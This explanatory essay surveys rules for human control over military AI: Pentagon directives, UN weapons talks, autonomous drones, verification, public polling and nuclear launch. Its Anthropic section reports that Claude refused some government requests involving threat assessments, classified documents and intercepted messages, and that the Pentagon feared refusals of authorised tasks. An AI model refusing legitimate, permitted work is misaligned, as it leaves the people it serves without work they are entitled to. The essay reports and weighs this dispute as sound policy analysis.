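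American policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and last revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) cites a report for Congress that found the Pentagon had chosen the wording of the earlier version to leave flexibility. The paper also explains that the earlier version did not ban AI systems from making decisions about force. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and Pentagon officials decide it when they review a weapon.

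The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to a more basic problem: no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

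The armed forces had already revised their targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg saw the document, which is unpublished but not secret, and NDTV published the report in English as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise is stronger than anything in the directive, but it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

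Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which a British group called Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains it as requiring a person who understands the system's behaviour, follows it as it happens, has a real chance to intervene if it goes wrong, and answers for the result, rather than someone who is only formally in the loop.

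The third wording comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the American term, "judgement", and the campaigners' term, "control". The drafts listed ways to achieve this, such as limiting what a weapon can target, where it can attack and how long it can operate.

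### Drones with a six-hour limit

Suppose a commander sends a dozen drones at six in the morning to destroy rocket launchers in a valley. Recent pictures show no civilians there. She limits the drones to launchers, the valley and the hours before noon. At nine, refugees stop to rest next to a launcher beside a road. At eleven, while they are still there, a drone finds the launcher and destroys it without asking anyone.

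| Wording | Are the drones allowed? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably | Whether Pentagon officials think the limits set at six were enough |
| Meaningful human control, in the strict sense above | Only if someone can watch the drones and stop them | Whether the radio link works |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Probably, if the limits are tight | Whether six hours was too long for this valley |

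The commander did make a decision, but she based it on conditions in the valley at six. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that someone who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. Her information also becomes less reliable with time. If there is a 5% chance in any hour that civilians will move in beside a launcher, the chance that none have done so is 77% after five hours (0.95⁵) and 54% after twelve. To be at least 90% sure that none had, a commander would have to recall the drones after two hours.

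None of the three wordings contains a figure like 90%, so someone still has to compare the harm of killing refugees with the harm of leaving the launchers alone, just as a ship's captain weighs a wrongful strike against a missed attack. The wordings differ on who makes the comparison and when. The American directive can leave it to the commander at six, while strict meaningful control gives another person a chance to make it again at eleven.

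But under the strict version, an enemy who jams the radio link could make the drones unlawful, or useless if they were programmed to stop when they lost contact. Requiring real-time intervention would also rule out a ship's automatic gun, which few people want to ban, because the crew can switch it off but have no time to reconsider each incoming missile. Supporters can reply that the gun shoots mainly at missiles, in a small area around the ship. This is sensible, but it relies on limits set in advance, which is how the commander defended her drones.

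The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a rule for part of the problem that is easier to apply than one about appropriate or meaningful control. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The commander could then send her drones after launchers, under restrictions, but not after soldiers. The rule wouldn't have saved the refugees, because the drone was aiming at the launcher.

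### What the Geneva conference decided

At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts had earlier reached consensus on elements of a possible text but had not settled its legal status.

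Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had used a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. The committee can pass resolutions by majority, but they don't bind states that disagree.

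Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the two-year mandate a "concrete result". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both the praise and the regret are reasonable, because states had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything, but the mandate allows them to spend two more years drafting a non-binding text.

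Even a strong protocol might not have applied to the attack on the school in Minab, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and people approved this strike, reportedly on Maven's recommendation. E-International Relations argues that software that ranks targets changes a decision even when a person still formally makes it, just as changing an ingredient changes a dish. War on the Rocks argues that states can ban a physical weapon but will find it much harder to regulate a judgement built into a process. It recommends that allied governments agree which judgements should stay human before they fully integrate these systems.

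### Speed, rivals and verification

The war in Ukraine is the best current argument against keeping a person in every decision loop. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to an elite Russian drone unit. Frontline units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and evacuating a wounded soldier takes between one and three days. A government in this position has a strong moral reason to replace soldiers with machines.

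Remote control meets part of this need. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places. But operators can review only so many targets, and the fighting may move faster than they can react. The article warns that armies may then keep a human in the loop in name only. A rule that required approval of every attack could make this worse, because an army that couldn't properly review every attack might have someone approve them all anyway.

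Speed is a weaker argument against limits that a commander sets beforehand. A drone that reacts in a tenth of a second can still stay inside an assigned valley and stop at noon. Ukraine, which needs these weapons more urgently than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

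Rivals are a harder problem. Suppose two hostile states each decide whether to limit their autonomous weapons, and these invented scores show how well one of them does:

| | Rival keeps limits | Rival drops limits |
|---|---|---|
| We keep limits | 3 | 1 |
| We drop limits | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, we do better by dropping the limits. The rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty can solve it if cheats are likely enough to be caught. Let q be the chance that the rival discovers our cheating and drops its own limits in response. Cheating is then worth

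4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q,

which is less than 3 only when q is above ½.

For autonomous weapons, q may be well below that. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval or attacks by itself depends on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. A state that doubts its rivals' honesty therefore has a serious reason not to sign.

But the scores depend on the assumption that dropping the limits brings a military advantage. That is doubtful for a weapon whose behaviour its own side can't predict, because it may attack friendly troops. States would lose little by giving up such weapons, even without inspections. A ban on targeting people would require a much greater sacrifice, since an army short of infantry may badly want weapons that do this.

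Opponents of a treaty also point out that the laws of war already apply. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whether or not a machine is involved. But those duties leave a lot to the judgement of whoever uses the weapon, and courts rarely convict anyone for an honest mistake. A rule about a weapon's design applies before anyone makes a mistake. The UN human rights office adds that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Criminals won't obey a treaty, but they may find the weapons harder to buy if fewer factories make them.

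The case for banning unpredictable weapons therefore seems strong. The case for limits on area and duration seems nearly as strong, since careful armies already use them. A ban on all autonomous attacks on people might save more civilians, but it depends much more on trusting rivals or finding a way to check their software. Waiting also has a drawback, because armies are building their forces around autonomy in the meantime. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and exactly two months later a memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

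### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If no treaty or policy forbids a weapon, the company that makes its software may try to forbid it. Anthropic, whose language model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so those terms would have allowed the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude.

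In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) sets out each side's reasons. Anthropic argued that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. Pentagon officials argued that commanders couldn't be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it, though they did not claim that Anthropic had secretly tampered with it. According to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

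Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about Claude's reliability. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to help. Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons is a forecast about how well the model would perform, so it would no longer apply if models became accurate enough. Its reason for the limit on surveillance would still apply, since more accurate software could make surveillance more intrusive.

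The courts have so far considered narrower questions and reached different answers under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk mainly in terms of an adversary who might sabotage government systems, and she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation 2–1 under a statute that covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges held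 that the designation depends on what the company does, not why, though they did not doubt its good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling doesn't stop other parts of the government from using Claude. Anthropic said afterward that it was considering further review, and the ruling apparently still stood in early December.

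The Pentagon has a good democratic argument that a general shouldn't need a supplier's permission for a lawful operation. Citizens can vote out a government that uses weapons badly, but not a company's managers. But this argument doesn't show that a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose, because the Pentagon can buy from another company that accepts its terms. A company's limits also aren't a good substitute for public rules, because they apply only to its own model, the company can change them, and a competitor can win the contract by setting no limits.

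### What people in nine countries accept

Voters can restrain a government only if they care about the issue, and Jungherr and colleagues give some idea of whether they do. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table shows the average ratings for three of these uses. It also shows how strongly participants agreed, on average and again from 1 to 7, that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

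| | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
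| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (The paper once gives the midpoint as 3.5.) People in every country also agreed, usually strongly, that machines should never decide life and death without human control. These answers are hard to reconcile, but the question about the autonomous system described a "defence system" destroying "enemy units", which may have made people think of missiles or tanks rather than people. Some people may also sincerely hold the principle but make an exception when the machine is defending them. More than a fifth of the Americans didn't rate the autonomous system, which suggests that many people have no settled view.

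Approval of military AI depended mainly on what people thought of AI in general. Average support across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief that AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, but predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. They may think their own country can't go without a dangerous technology, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

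Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and people in different countries may use the scale differently, so the order of the countries in the table doesn't mean much. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have seen these weapons used or been attacked with them. Still, the results suggest that a government would meet some public resistance to fully autonomous killing, but little to software that picks targets for a person to approve. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to force governments to regulate systems like Maven.

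### Nuclear launch

States have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over any other weapon. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Russia had made no comparable promise by May 2024, when an American official urged it and China to make one. Neither the 2022 promise nor the Biden-Xi statement binds India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

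Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch are easier to make than promises about drones, because leaders have little wish to hand over their power to start a nuclear war and so give up almost nothing. The agreement between Biden and Xi is one sentence that does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. It is still useful because it gives officials on both sides a reason to object if someone proposes automatic launch.

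The United States has also put part of its promise into law. The defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing the decision, as well as carrying it out. Edwards reports that Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced that guidance, but it could not repeal the 2025 act.

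The word "informing" matters because a president can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for nearly everything he knows. Satellites and radar detect the missiles, software classifies them, and he may have only minutes to respond. Petrov had to decide whether to believe a warning of this kind. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is about

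0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

A president who saw only "attack detected" might greatly overestimate the chance that the attack was real. Even if 99 out of 100 of the system's alarms were false, a president's decision to launch in response would still satisfy the statement that Biden and Xi made. A better commitment would also cover the warning, for example by requiring a person who can explain why the alarm might be false and confirmation from a separate kind of sensor. Real warning systems use several sensors. Better software could greatly reduce false alarms, but it could also make officers less likely to doubt those that remain.

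### The decision to go to war

Rules for autonomous weapons apply only after somebody has decided to fight. The political theorist Toni Erskine leads a project at the Australian National University on how AI might affect that earlier decision. She and Steven Miller of Harvard identified four complications in 2024:

1. Machines may displace human judgement, with effects on deterrence and a risk of unintended escalation.
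2. Automation bias may lead officials to accept a machine's output without using their own expertise.
3. If nobody can explain how a system reached its output, the decision to fight may lose legitimacy at home and abroad.
4. AI may worsen existing weaknesses in how governments make decisions and disrupt the chain of command.

Suppose software forecasts an 80% chance that a neighbour will attack within three days, and the generals advise the cabinet to strike first. The cabinet would still make the decision, but relying on the forecast could cause problems. The neighbour may be moving troops because its own software predicts an attack, so the two forecasts could start a war that neither government wanted. Ministers may hesitate to question the 80% because none of them could produce a better estimate. If the intelligence service runs the software, a foreign minister who might know that the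 troop movements are a bluff may hear about the forecast too late to object.

Legitimacy is the hardest of these problems to solve with better technology. A state that strikes first has to persuade its own citizens and other governments that it acted in self-defence. It can show them photographs of tanks, but it can't easily explain how a model combined those photographs with a thousand secret reports to estimate an 80% chance of attack. Once the state has struck, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

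Even if the 80% forecast were accurate, ministers would still have to decide whether that chance of being attacked justified the certain deaths of people in a country that had not yet attacked, and whether three days of diplomacy were worth the loss of surprise. No wording discussed in Geneva applies to that choice. A government could adopt its own rule requiring ministers to record their own reasons for war separately from the forecast and defend them before parliament.
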